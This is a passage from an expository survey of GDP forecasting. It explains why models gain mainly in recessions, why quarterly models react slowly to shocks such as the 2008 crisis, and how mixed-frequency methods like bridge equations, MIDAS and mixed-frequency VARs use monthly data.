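| All 107 | Five indicators | 2.082 | 1.906 | 1.723 | 1.605 | 0.77 |
| All 107 | 12 indicators | 2.074 | 1.831 | 1.693 | 1.622 | 0.78 |
| 93 in expansion | AR(2) | 1.710 | 1.705 | 1.692 | 1.691 | 1.00 |
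| 93 in expansion | Five indicators | 1.731 | 1.669 | 1.647 | 1.567 | 0.93 |
| 93 in expansion | 12 indicators | 1.696 | 1.678 | 1.708 | 1.631 | 0.96 |
| 14 in recession | AR(2) | 4.339 | 3.802 | 3.751 | 3.720 | 1.00 |
| 14 in recession | Five indicators | 3.636 | 3.042 | 2.160 | 1.835 | 0.49 |
| 14 in recession | 12 indicators | 3.709 | 2.630 | 1.590 | 1.556 | 0.42 |

At the last forecast origin, the 12-indicator model's error was 22 percent smaller than the AR(2)'s over the whole sample. It was 3.5 percent smaller in expansions and 58 percent smaller in recessions, so the overall figure is not typical of either phase.

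Multiplying each squared RMSFE by its number of quarters gives the total squared error, which shows where the gain came from:

AR(2): 93 × 1.691² + 14 × 3.72² ≈ 266 + 194 = 460

12 indicators: 93 × 1.631² + 14 × 1.556² ≈ 247 + 34 = 281

The total falls by 179, and the 14 recession quarters account for 160 of that, or about 90 percent. The average recession quarter contributed a little over 11 to the gain, and the average expansion quarter contributed 0.2.

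The 90 percent figure is specific to this model and this forecast origin. For the five-indicator model, the same calculation gives about 80 percent, because that model was 7 percent better than the AR(2) in expansions. For forecasts made in the third month of the quarter, the 12-indicator model was slightly worse than the AR(2) in expansions, so its whole advantage came from recessions.

The larger model's errors in recessions started large, but by the last origin, when most of the quarter's monthly data were available, its RMSFE was 1.556 in recessions and 1.631 in expansions. The AR(2)'s RMSFE was still more than twice as large in recessions as in expansions. Chauvet and Potter's finding that recessions are harder to forecast therefore applies to forecasts that use little information about the quarter itself.

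Tying with the AR(2) in expansions also shows little forecasting skill, because the AR(2) itself did hardly better there than a forecast that repeats average past growth. Siliverstovs found that, at the last forecast origin, the average-growth forecast's error was 1 percent larger than the AR(2)'s in expansions and 21 percent larger in recessions. Little of the quarter-to-quarter variation in growth during expansions seems to have been predictable with these methods.

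Averaging over recessions and expansions can also hide an indicator's value. When Siliverstovs tried the 12 indicators one at a time, the backcast from housing starts was slightly less accurate than the AR(2)'s over the whole sample. In recessions it was about as accurate as the backcasts from the best single indicators, which beat the AR(2) by roughly 30 percent, but in expansions it was the least accurate of the 12.

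Extra data can also help in expansions. The Cleveland Fed working paper *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates* reports forecasts of GDP growth from components of spending, such as household consumption. These forecasts beat the AR(2) one to three quarters ahead, most visibly in recessions, though the gains in expansions are modest.

### A running total of squared errors

An analyst can find the decisive quarters without choosing any dates in advance. Welch and Goyal introduced the cumulated squared-error difference in a 2008 study of stock returns. For a benchmark B and a model M, its value at quarter t is

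D(t) = Σ [e_B(s)² − e_M(s)²], summed over all quarters s up to t

If the model is a little more accurate in most quarters, a plot of D rises steadily. If neither forecast is systematically better, the line stays roughly level. A jump marks a quarter in which one forecast had a much larger error than the other.

Suppose the benchmark predicts growth of 1 percent, the model predicts −4 percent, and output shrinks at a rate of 6 percent. The errors are 7 and 2 points, so D rises by 49 − 4 = 45 in one quarter. At the 0.2 per quarter that the 12-indicator model gained in expansions, D would take more than 50 years to rise by the same amount.

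In Siliverstovs's plots, the line was largely level in expansions and jumped in recessions. Most of the evidence for the larger models came from the 2007–09 recession. The pattern is therefore strong evidence against a steady gain, but weaker evidence about whether every recession brings a gain of similar size.

The height of D is in squared percentage points, so it does not show how much a jump changes the ratio that studies usually quote. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, proposed a companion measure. It orders the quarters by the absolute size of the gap in squared error, smallest first. It then recomputes the relative mean squared error each time a quarter joins the sample:

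R(k) = [Σ e_M² / Σ e_B²] − 1, summed over the k quarters with the smallest gaps

With all quarters included, R equals the ordinary relative mean squared error minus one. If R stays near zero for most of the sample and falls sharply once the last few quarters are included, the ranking depends on those quarters.

### Ordinary quarters after 2009

Most of the studies above end in 2010 or 2011, too early to show what happened in the expansion that followed. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) covers nearly all of it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs a dynamic factor model that produces a new nowcast every week. Siliverstovs collected 21 nowcasts for each quarter from early 2002 to mid-2020, the first made 20 weeks before the advance GDP estimate and the last in the week of its release, and compared them with a benchmark forecast of average past growth.

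Siliverstovs applied the rearranged measure with the quarters grouped by period. The sample starts with 65 expansion quarters, 42 of them after the 2008 crisis, then adds the seven quarters of the 2007–09 recession, and finally the first two quarters of 2020. The table gives the factor model's relative RMSFE after adding each group, calculated as the square root of the reported ratio of mean squared errors.

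| Nowcast made | Expansions only | With the 2007–09 recession | With early 2020 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks before the advance estimate | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 10 weeks before | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| In the week of the estimate | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

In expansions, the factor model was worse than a constant until about four weeks before the GDP release, and after that the two were about equal. Ten weeks before the release, adding the seven recession quarters changed the factor model's result from 13 percent worse than the constant to 17 percent better. At 20 weeks, the second quarter of 2020 alone reversed the ranking.

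The New York Fed began publishing its nowcasts in 2016, and its staff later simulated nowcasts for 2002–2015. The gain in 2007–09 therefore comes from a model whose designers knew about the crisis. Hindsight would normally help a model, so it is unlikely to explain the poor result in expansions.

Fossati (2018), in *A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework*, dropped the NBER dates and used only the gap in loss between two forecasts. Loss is a penalty for forecast errors, such as the squared error. The test assumes that the average gap can differ between two unobserved states, and it estimates the average gap in each state and the probability of staying there. A permanent change in the ranking is a special case in which the economy enters the second state and never leaves.

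For real-time forecasts of US GDP growth, Fossati estimated an average gap in accuracy of 24.7 in one state and −0.06 in the other. The probability of staying in the same state from one quarter to the next was 0.48 for the large-gap state and 0.98 for the near-zero one. A state with staying probability p lasts 1/(1 − p) quarters on average, so the large gap lasts about two quarters and the near-zero gap about 50. The 0.48 has a standard error of 0.25, so the two-quarter estimate is rough. Even so, the estimates fit short episodes in which one forecast was far better, not a lasting change in the ranking.

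Fossati also showed why standard tests can miss such episodes. In a simulation using the actual dates of US recessions, one model always predicted zero growth and the other used a noisy signal of recession. The two were about equally accurate on average over the 124 forecast quarters, and tests on the full sample found no difference. Testing recessions and expansions separately showed that the model with the signal was better in recessions and worse in expansions.

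### The same pattern in 216 series

GDP growth might be a special case, so Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, repeated the exercise for 216 quarterly US series, with forecasts from 1985 to 2018. They compared an autoregression with four lags to the same equation plus five factors extracted from about 100 other series. The data are revised and include nothing on the quarters being forecast, so these are forecasts, not nowcasts. For the longer horizons, they extended each recession by one or three quarters, because growth over a whole year still includes the slump after output has begun to recover. The ratios for GDP growth are below.

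| Growth over the next | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Half-year | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Year | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.76 |

In forecasting growth over a year, the factor model looks 9 percent better than the autoregression overall, but it was 23 percent worse in expansions, which cover most of the period.

The factor model beat the autoregression one quarter ahead for 39 percent of the 216 series in expansions and 62 percent in recessions. For forecasts over a year, the shares were 25 and 69 percent. The quarterly gaps between the two models stayed close to zero in long expansions, and Siliverstovs and Wochner point to the 1990s and the 2010s in particular. The small gaps in the 2010s are further evidence against a lasting change in 2008, and this evidence covers far more of the economy than GDP.

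Siliverstovs and Wochner call recessions "breadwinners" because a few quarters account for most of the elaborate model's advantage. For some series, recessions reduced the advantage instead. The factor model's one-quarter forecasts of consumer prices were as accurate as the autoregression's in expansions but 34 percent worse in recessions. For about half of the price series, a few very bad quarters accounted for the factor model's poor result.

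### Is a gain in recessions the gain that counts?

A policymaker might reply that this matters little, because forecast users need accuracy most when output is collapsing and central banks and governments have to make their largest decisions. A model that is only as accurate as a constant forecast for ten years, but then halves the error in a slump, would be well worth having.

The GDP figures of Siliverstovs and Wochner show how strong this reply is. Let w be the share of the autoregression's total squared error that falls in recessions. The ratios for the next quarter then have to satisfy

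1.018² = w × 0.768² + (1 − w) × 1.166²

which gives w of about 0.42, from roughly a tenth of the quarters. The factor model saved 41 percent of the squared error in recessions and added 36 percent in expansions. On those numbers, it becomes the better choice as soon as a given squared error costs about 1.2 times as much in a recession as in an expansion. Many users would accept that weighting, and they would prefer the factor model even though it was worse in most quarters.

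Comparing forecasts only in quarters chosen by their outcomes, such as recessions, can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose growth is −4 percent in one quarter out of ten and 3 percent in the others, and nobody can tell in advance which is coming. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average, 2.3 percent. In the slumps, a forecaster who always predicts −4 percent is exactly right, while one who always predicts 2.3 percent misses by 6.3 points. Over all quarters, however, the RMSFE is 6.6 points for the forecaster who predicts −4 percent and 2.1 points for the one who predicts 2.3 percent.

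*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that even the most skilful forecasts look bad when they are judged only on extreme outcomes and much of the variation is unpredictable. It also discusses research on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, in which forecasters who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a crisis can exaggerate the risk of one without penalty.

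Business-cycle phases also have this problem, because the NBER considers output, among other things, when it dates a recession. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that separating forecasts into groups by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. A table should therefore never report errors for recessions without those for expansions. A model that does well in recessions because it predicts them too often will have larger errors in expansions. The 12-indicator backcast passes this check, since it was slightly more accurate than the AR(2) in expansions as well. The one-quarter-ahead factor forecast does less well, because its accuracy in recessions came with 17 percent larger errors in expansions.

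For probability forecasts there is a cleaner way to emphasise recessions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* applies a weighted score to US GDP growth:

score = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that growth is z or less, y is actual growth, and 1(y ≤ z) equals one if growth was z or less and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. One version sets the weight w(z) to one for growth rates up to 0.1 and to zero above that, so the score measures only how well the forecast handled the risk of stagnation or decline. It still counts every quarter, so a forecaster who keeps predicting slumps that never come gets a poor score.

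Switching models with the business cycle, as Chauvet and Potter recommend, is hard in practice because the NBER dates phases only afterwards. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. A forecaster who always knew the phase could have used the autoregression in expansions and the factor model in recessions. By the GDP ratios above, this would have made the one-quarter-ahead error about 9 percent lower than the autoregression's, while using the factor model all the time made it 2 percent higher. The 9 percent is an upper limit on the gain from switching between these two models by NBER phase, since nobody knows the phase in time.

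An estimated probability of recession can replace the missing dates. *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity* (Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2025) estimates it from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which is available at once, and adds it to an autoregression. In a real-time test on US data from 1981 to 2016, which includes the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s, this forecast beat the plain autoregression over the whole period and by more in recessions. The gain was largest a year ahead, where the models in the previous section had almost no lead. In recessions, its errors were up to 30 percent smaller than those of the best nonlinear alternative, but it beat Markov-switching autoregressions only at three and four quarters ahead.

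## Why do quarterly models adapt slowly to a sudden shock?

Models that use only quarterly data fall behind other forecasts mostly in recessions, when growth drops far below its recent values within a few months. They adapt slowly partly because of the publication calendar and partly because of their equations. A made-up forecast with round numbers helps to separate the two causes.

### One shock in a simple model

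The simplest autoregression, an AR(1), uses one past quarter:

forecast = μ + φ(y − μ)

Here μ is average growth and y is growth in the latest published quarter. The persistence, φ, is the share of any gap between y and μ that carries over into the next quarter. Suppose average growth is 0.7 percent a quarter, persistence is 0.3 and the latest figure is −0.5 percent. The forecast is 0.7 + 0.3 × (−0.5 − 0.7) = 0.34 percent. If output then falls by 2.0 percent, the forecast was 2.34 percentage points too high.

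Once the statistical agency publishes the fall, the model's forecast for the following quarter becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × (−2.0 − 0.7) = −0.11. The forecast it made for that quarter two quarters ahead was 0.59. With no change in the model's parameters, the forecast has fallen by 0.70 points, which is the persistence times the forecast error (0.3 × 2.34).

Re-estimating the parameters adds less. If 100 past quarters average 0.7 and the new quarter is −2.0, the mean falls to (100 × 0.7 − 2.0) / 101, or 0.67. A rolling window of 40 quarters drops the oldest quarter for each new one it adds, so if the dropped quarter was average, the mean falls to 0.63.

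| What the forecaster has updated | Mean | Persistence | Forecast for the quarter after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the fall is still unpublished | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Latest growth figure | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Latest figure, and the mean of 101 quarters | 0.67 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| Latest figure, and the mean of the last 40 quarters | 0.63 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Latest figure, and mean and persistence on 101 quarters | 0.67 | 0.375 | −0.33 |

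The last row assumes that growth had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over the 100 quarters. The persistence estimate rises in that row because the fall followed an already weak quarter, which is evidence that weakness carries over. If the fall had followed a quarter of average growth, the estimate would have stayed at 0.30.

Even in the last row, the latest growth figure accounts for about three-quarters of the revision (0.70 of 0.92 points). That figure becomes available only after the quarter of the fall has ended, so the forecast for that quarter stays at 0.34, whatever happens to jobs or factory output in the meantime.

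VARs and DSGE models use the same arithmetic with several variables instead of one. Wieland and Wolters re-estimated their six models every quarter, but this did not help predict the fall in output in late 2008.

Long samples also make estimates of risk slow to adjust. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) checked the probability forecasts of the Smets–Wouters model, a widely used DSGE model. If such forecasts are well calibrated, about one outcome in five falls in each fifth of the forecast distribution. For output growth, too many outcomes fell in the middle fifth, so the forecast distribution was too wide. A possible reason is that the estimation sample included the volatile years before 1984, while all the forecasts were for later, mostly calmer years. The estimated size of the shocks was then roughly an average of the two eras.

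### Information that is months old

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. A quarterly model run that November or December used GDP data up to the third quarter, which ended only two weeks after the filing. The first GDP estimate for the fourth quarter appeared at the end of January 2009, four and a half months after Lehman failed. The monthly reports published in between had no effect on the model's forecast.

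The 2001 recession shows the same delay on a smaller scale. In the second quarter of 2001, nowcasts by Federal Reserve staff and the SPF were much closer to the actual downturn than the nowcast from one of the large DSGE models in Wieland and Wolters's test. When Wieland and Wolters gave four of their models the Fed staff's nowcast as a starting point, the models' forecasts for later quarters became much more alike, because much of their disagreement had been about the current quarter.

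Fresher information doesn't guarantee a better nowcast. One quarter earlier, Fed staff had estimated that output was already shrinking. That was far too pessimistic, and the DSGE model was closer even though it had no data newer than the previous quarter's.

### First figures that were too high

When the new GDP figure arrives, it may understate the shock. BEA first estimated that US output shrank at an annualised rate of 3.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2008, but had revised this to 8.9 percent by its annual revision of July 2011. These are quarterly falls of about 0.96 and 2.30 percent. The AR(1) above forecasts growth of 0.20 percent for the next quarter from the first figure, and a decline of 0.20 percent from the later one. A model with the right equation can therefore forecast a return to growth because its starting figure is wrong.

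Shrestha and Marini measured how far estimates of year-on-year growth moved between the first release and the release two years later. For the United States, the average absolute revision rose from 0.53 percentage points for quarters before 2008 to 1.13 for quarters from 2008 on. For the United Kingdom it rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and for Italy from 0.16 to 0.45. Revisions became smaller in seven of the 16 countries, including Japan, Canada and Germany.

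The direction of the revisions matters as much as their size. In the United States, the average revision from 2008 on was −1.13 points, the same size as the average absolute revision, so practically every revision was downward. In the United Kingdom, the average was close to zero because large downward revisions for 2008 offset large upward ones for late 2009. British forecasters therefore started from figures that were too high as the slump deepened and too low as it ended, which would have delayed a model's response both times.

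Waiting a few months for revised data would not have solved this. The average US revision was only −0.12 points in the first three months after the initial release, but −0.66 points between one and two years after it, when annual business and consumer surveys became available. The first estimates for 2008 and 2009 also showed growth in one quarter each for Canada, France, Japan and the United States where the later estimate showed a fall.

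### The pull back to average

The AR(1) forecast for h quarters ahead is

forecast = μ + φʰ(y − μ)

After an extremely bad quarter with growth of −2.0, the model forecasts growth of −0.11, 0.46 and 0.63 for the next three quarters, which is almost normal within nine months. It predicts such a quick recovery because forecasters normally set all future shocks to zero, as Wieland and Wolters did for each of their models. The forecast therefore assumes that whatever pushed output down is over and only its fading effects remain.

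When bad shocks arrive in a run, a model that pulls its forecasts towards the average is too high each time, because it keeps predicting a recovery that does not come. The pull works well once the shocks stop. In the fourth quarter of 2001, the Fed staff and SPF forecasts implied a deeper recession, while the large DSGE model predicted the recovery that took place. A weaker pull towards the average would have made the DSGE forecast worse.

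### When the average itself moves

From the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed an explanation of why forecasts fail repeatedly in the same direction. In their account, the usual culprit is a shift in the mean around which the economy moves. Suppose the true mean changes from μ to μ*, while the forecaster keeps using μ. The forecast error, actual growth minus the forecast, is then

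error = (1 − φ)(μ* − μ) + ε

where ε is the ordinary random shock. If average growth drops from 0.7 to −0.3 and persistence stays at 0.3, the forecast is too high by 0.7 points on average, every quarter, until someone changes the model.

A change in persistence harms forecasts much less than a change in the mean. When persistence changes, the forecast error is (φ* − φ)(y − μ) + ε. If persistence rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the forecast is 0.3 points too high when the latest figure is one point below average and 0.3 points too low when it is one point above. These errors roughly cancel over time, so a model whose coefficients have all changed somewhat can still forecast tolerably, while one with an outdated mean forecasts badly quarter after quarter.

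The standard fix is an intercept correction, which adds the last forecast error to the next forecast. After a shift, the last error contains the bias, so adding it removes the bias. But it also adds last quarter's random shock, which doubles the random part of the squared error. If the bias is 0.7 points and the random shock has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correction lowers the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) from √(0.49 + 0.25) = 0.86 to √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. If no shift has occurred, the correction raises the RMSFE from 0.50 to 0.71, so correcting all the time makes forecasts less accurate in calm years.

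An intercept correction cannot help before the shift, because the last forecast error still comes from the old regime. It also cannot be made until GDP is published, and if the first estimate is too high, the correction will be too small.

In the worked example, the correction lowers the forecast for the next quarter from −0.11 to −2.45. If growth recovers to zero, the corrected forecast is off by 2.45 points and the plain one by 0.11. The corrected forecast is more accurate only if growth is below about −1.3, halfway between the two. Nobody can tell from a single bad quarter whether the mean has moved or an unusually large shock has hit.

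Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, estimate that US trend GDP growth also fell gradually, from 3.7 percent a year in 1965 to 2.5 percent in 2005, mainly because the labour force grew more slowly. A model with one fixed mean, estimated on data since 1959, would overstate average growth in the 2010s. This would make its forecasts of the recovery persistently too optimistic, but would explain little of a miss of several points in late 2008.

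### Credit and financial conditions

A model cannot respond to information it does not contain. Del Negro and Schorfheide started with the Smets–Wouters model, which uses quarterly data on output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the Fed's policy interest rate. They added survey data on long-run inflation expectations. None of these series directly shows whether firms can still borrow.

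Their second version includes financial frictions, meaning that firms pay more to borrow when their own capital is thin. In simplified form,

expected credit spread = ζ × (value of the firm's capital − firm's own equity) + risk

with capital and equity in logarithms and ζ a positive number. When asset prices fall, equity shrinks faster than the capital it helps to finance, so the spread widens. Investment then drops, which lowers asset prices further. To measure the spread, Del Negro and Schorfheide used the gap between the interest rates on medium-grade (Baa) corporate bonds and ten-year Treasury bonds.

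The third version adds the averages of that spread and the policy rate for the quarter just ended, which are available weeks before GDP. The table shows what each version would have forecast on 10 January 2009, the date the Blue Chip survey appeared, for growth in the fourth quarter of 2008. The figures are quarterly and not annualised.

| Forecast | Latest financial data | Growth, fourth quarter of 2008 | Actual minus forecast |
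|---|---|---|---|
| Without financial frictions | policy rate, third quarter | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| With financial frictions | policy rate and spread, third quarter | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| With financial frictions and current data | policy rate and spread, fourth quarter | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Blue Chip survey | everything published by early January | −1.3 | −0.4 |

Actual growth was about −1.7 percent. Adding financial frictions and a credit spread to the model cut the original forecast error of 2.2 points by 0.5, and adding the fourth-quarter values of the spread and policy rate cut it by another 1.3. Omitting the spread was therefore part of the problem, but including it with data a quarter old was of limited use.

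One reason is that quarterly models use quarterly averages, which understate a shock that comes late in the quarter. If the spread is 3 points for the first eleven weeks and 5 points for the last two, the quarterly average is 3.3, which looks like a modest rise. Lehman failed about two weeks before the end of the third quarter, so it had little effect on that quarter's average spread.

By 10 January the quarter was over, so the third version's estimate was a backcast rather than a prediction of the collapse, and it needed the full quarter's average spread. In July 2008, the versions with financial frictions forecast roughly zero growth for the fourth quarter and no strong rebound in 2009, while Blue Chip and the model without frictions expected a weak 2008 followed by a rebound. The actual fall was almost inside the 90 percent range of the July forecasts with frictions, but outside the range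 of every version's October 2007 forecast. Adding frictions raised the estimated probability of a severe fall, but the central forecast did not come close to the actual fall until the quarter had ended.

In a blog post about the same forecasts, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide described the model without frictions as being in "la-la land" in January 2009. With the full data, though, that model can account for the recession. It attributes the fall in output mainly to shocks to households' discount rate and to the efficiency of investment, which both stand in for trouble in financial markets. The model can identify these shocks after they happen, but it uses no credit data that would reveal them earlier.

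In forecasts four quarters ahead, the model without financial frictions was more accurate on average from the early 1990s to 2011, but the version with frictions was more accurate during the crisis. A forecaster relying on average past accuracy in 2007 would probably have chosen the model without frictions. Del Negro and Hasegawa's results from combining the two models are somewhat encouraging. In their estimates, which used the data available at the time, the weight on the version with frictions was well above zero even in calm periods and rose before Lehman failed.

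Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014) argue in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* that a DSGE model with financial frictions that was available before the crisis successfully predicts a sharp contraction. Their argument counters the claim that economic theory could not account for such an event. It is weaker evidence of what forecasters could have achieved, because researchers chose this model after they knew that credit had mattered.

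The DSGE models and Stock and Watson's model also lack a lower limit on interest rates, so they imply a policy rate below what the Fed could set. The Smets–Wouters model treats the gap between this rate and the actual rate as a series of unexpected tightenings of monetary policy, which, in the model, deepened the recession.

### Larger shocks or changed responses?

Forecasters disagree about whether the economy itself behaved differently after 2007 or only suffered larger shocks. Stock and Watson argue for larger shocks. They estimated a six-factor model of 200 quarterly US series on data from 1959 to the third quarter of 2007. They then gave the same model the later values of the six factors, and no other new data, and checked how well it predicted the individual series.

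The old model did about as well as in earlier downturns. Over the 15 quarters from the end of 2007, the factors explained 64 percent of the variation in quarterly GDP growth and 96 percent for employment. The share for GDP growth was also 64 percent after the 2001 peak, and between 73 and 85 percent after the six peaks from 1960 to 1990. Tests rejected the hypothesis of unchanged loadings (the coefficients that link each series to the factors) for 15 percent of the series, or for 12 percent when the comparison period started in 1984. About 5 percent would be rejected by chance. The rejections were concentrated in commodity prices, money and the duration of unemployment. Stock and Watson also found no sign of an additional "financial crisis" factor.

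The change was in the size of the surprises, which in the fourth quarter of 2008 were about eight standard deviations for housing starts, for the VIX (an index of expected share-price volatility) and for the TED spread between interbank and Treasury interest rates. The experiment tests whether responses were stable, not whether the forecaster could have predicted the crisis, because the forecaster receives the factors in advance. Stock and Watson acknowledge that their formal tests may have little power with only 15 quarters after the break.

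Cheng, Liao and Schorfheide (2014), in *Shrinkage Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models with Structural Instabilities*, reached a different conclusion from similar series at monthly frequency. Their method can be used without knowing the date of a break or the number of factors. They found mild evidence that a new factor, which they interpret as financial, emerged at the start of the recession, and they found drastic changes in the loadings.

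Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers scale the factors and loadings. A factor model explains each series as a loading times a factor, and the data determine only the product. Suppose a series has a loading of 0.5 on a factor with a standard deviation of 1, and the factor's swings then double. A researcher who fixes the loading at 0.5 will conclude that the shocks doubled, while one who fixes the factor's standard deviation at 1 will conclude that the loading rose to 1.0. Stock and Watson fixed the size of the loadings, and Cheng and colleagues fixed the size of the factors.

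If there is one factor and its swings double, every loading appears to double. So if one series responds twice as strongly while another responds as before, something other than the size of the shock has changed. Cheng and colleagues say that higher factor volatility accounts for some, but not all, of the change they found.

A VAR avoids the problem because its variables are observed. *Have Standard VARs Remained Stable Since the Crisis?* (Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues, 2016) uses a four-variable VAR of GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate, with data from 1985 to mid-2015. Its prior makes each candidate break date and the possibility of no break equally likely. In the baseline, the estimated probability of a break in the second or third quarter of 2008 was 97 percent, and the probability of no break was close to zero. When the model allowed for occasional extreme shocks,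 some uncertainty remained about whether the break came in 2007 or 2008, but the probability of no break stayed at 1 percent or less.

When a VAR estimated on data up to mid-2008 is given the actual path of GDP, it predicts a much smaller rise in unemployment than occurred, and later a much slower fall. Payroll employment, when added to the model, roughly followed the predicted path. Adding a credit spread did not correct the model's unemployment predictions. The break therefore seems to lie mainly in the link between GDP and unemployment.

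The result of the VAR experiment can be reconciled with Stock and Watson's findings. Their factors draw on dozens of detailed employment and unemployment series, so their forecaster already had information about the labour market, whereas the forecaster in the VAR experiment had only GDP. In their tests, Stock and Watson also found instability in how long people stayed unemployed.

These views imply different remedies. If Stock and Watson are right, the old parameters are worth keeping, and the priority is to estimate the size of the shock sooner by updating the model's state with timely data. Discarding old data would then do harm. For example, a 40-quarter window ending in the third quarter of 2008 contains only one complete recession, the mild one of 2001, so it provides little information about deep slumps.

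If a new financial factor appeared, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, forecasters need financial series in the model and enough data from the crisis to estimate their effects. They cannot estimate the loadings on the new factor until it has affected the data, so this remedy takes time.

If the relationship between GDP and unemployment broke down, as the VAR evidence indicates, timely data can be misleading. A model that still relies on the old relationship would tend to overstate the fall in GDP when unemployment first rises, and later overstate the recovery. Forecasters would then need to re-estimate the model as well as use faster data.

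Aastveit and colleagues tested some remedies in real time, on forecasts from the third quarter of 2009 to early 2015. Compared with a constant-parameter VAR estimated on all data since 1985, a 20-year rolling window lowered the RMSFE for GDP growth by 3.5 percent one quarter ahead but raised it by 8 percent a year ahead. Averaging forecasts from windows of 8 to 30 years made the small VAR worse at both horizons, though it helped a 13-variable version a year ahead. A VAR with gradually changing parameters did better on GDP at both horizons, but not by a statistically significant margin. Aastveit and colleagues deliberately left out the recession quarters, so their results show only how the remedies performed after the shock.

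Aastveit and colleagues improved their VAR forecasts more consistently by starting each one from the SPF's nowcast, as Wieland and Wolters had done with their models. The forecasts also became more accurate a year ahead, whichever way the researchers treated the parameters.

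## How does a model use data that arrive inside the quarter?

A quarterly model that starts from the SPF's nowcast uses monthly data indirectly, through the panel's judgement. A model that uses the data directly needs an equation linking the monthly indicators to quarterly GDP. It must also handle the indicators' different publication delays, so some series end earlier than others. Forecasters call this uneven end to the data the ragged edge.

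### Bridge equations

The bridge equation is an early method, still common at central banks. It fills in an indicator's missing months, usually with an autoregression, before using the quarterly figure. With one indicator, the equation is

GDP growth = α + β × (quarterly growth of the indicator) + error

Foroni and Marcellino (2013), in *A Survey of Econometric Methods for Mixed-Frequency Data*, note that forecasters choose indicators because they are timely and track GDP, not because they cause it. The resulting forecasts cover the current quarter and perhaps one or two more.

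Suppose factory output was flat through the third quarter and fell by 2 percent in October, and a forecaster makes a nowcast at the end of November. An autoregression with a persistence of 0.2 predicts further falls of 0.4 percent in November and 0.08 percent in December, which would leave factory output for the quarter 2.3 percent below its third-quarter level. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the nowcast is 0.4 − 0.3 × 2.3 = −0.29 percent. If factory output instead falls by 2 percent in each of the three months, the quarterly fall is 3.9 percent and the same equation gives about −0.8 percent.

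The half-point gap comes entirely from the autoregression used to extrapolate the indicator. The pull back to average that slowed the quarterly models now acts on the indicator instead of GDP. In a 2008 study of euro-area growth in calmer years, which Foroni and Marcellino review, Marie Diron also found that extrapolating the monthly indicators was the main source of forecast error, while data revisions accounted for only a small share.

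### MIDAS regressions

MIDAS regressions, which Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004) introduced, skip the extrapolation. They relate growth h quarters ahead directly to the monthly values already published:

GDP growth = β₀ + β₁ × (c₀x₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_K x_K) + error

Here x₀ is the indicator's newest monthly value, x₁ the value one month earlier, and so on. Giving every month its own free coefficient would use up many parameters, so the standard version makes the weights follow a curve, the exponential Almon lag:

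c_k = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²), summed over j from 0 to K

The weights add up to one, so β₁ measures the indicator's total effect, while θ₁ and θ₂ determine how that effect is spread across months. With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = −0.1, the newest month gets 30 percent of the weight, the month before it 27 percent, and the month five months back 2 percent. If θ₁ is raised to 0.5, the weights first rise and then fall going back in time, peaking at 19 percent two and three months back. Jansen and colleagues use 13 monthly values of each indicator, and these three parameters determine the coefficients on all 13.

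In effect, the regression bases its forecast on what growth turned out to be in past quarters when the indicator looked as it does now, at the same point in the quarter. A forecast made a month later uses more data, so it needs a new regression, as does every other horizon. Each regression produces one number and does not forecast the indicator itself.

The assumed curve may be wrong. Adding past GDP growth also causes a problem, because last quarter's growth already reflects what the indicator did three months earlier. The indicator's estimated effect then recurs every three months, like a seasonal pattern that the economy does not have. Foroni and Marcellino describe a remedy by Clements and Galvão, which restricts the equation so that the recurring effects cancel out.

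Unrestricted MIDAS drops the curve and estimates a separate coefficient for each month by ordinary least squares. Schorfheide and Song use three such regressions, one for each month of the quarter. The regression at the end of the first month has nine coefficients: a constant, GDP in the last two quarters, and six monthly values of one indicator. The regression at the end of the second month adds the indicator's value for the first month of the quarter, and the one at the end of the third month also adds the value for the second, bringing the total to eleven coefficients.

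Schorfheide and Song chose this unrestricted version because Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher had found in simulations that it performs better than the Almon curve when the two frequencies are close, as months and quarters are. Jansen and colleagues, however, got larger errors without the curve for the euro area and most of their countries. The number of coefficients in an unrestricted regression also grows quickly with the number of indicators, which is why the 12-indicator model that did so well in US recessions needs its priors.

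### A monthly VAR in which GDP is mostly missing

The mixed-frequency VAR describes the economy month by month and includes GDP among the monthly variables, although US statisticians only measure it quarterly. In Schorfheide and Song's version,

x(t) = Φ₁x(t−1) + … + Φ_p x(t−p) + constant + shocks

where x(t) lists all the variables in month t and the Φ matrices hold the coefficients. A second equation connects unobserved monthly GDP to the published figure:

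quarterly GDP = ⅓ × (GDP in month 1 + GDP in month 2 + GDP in month 3)

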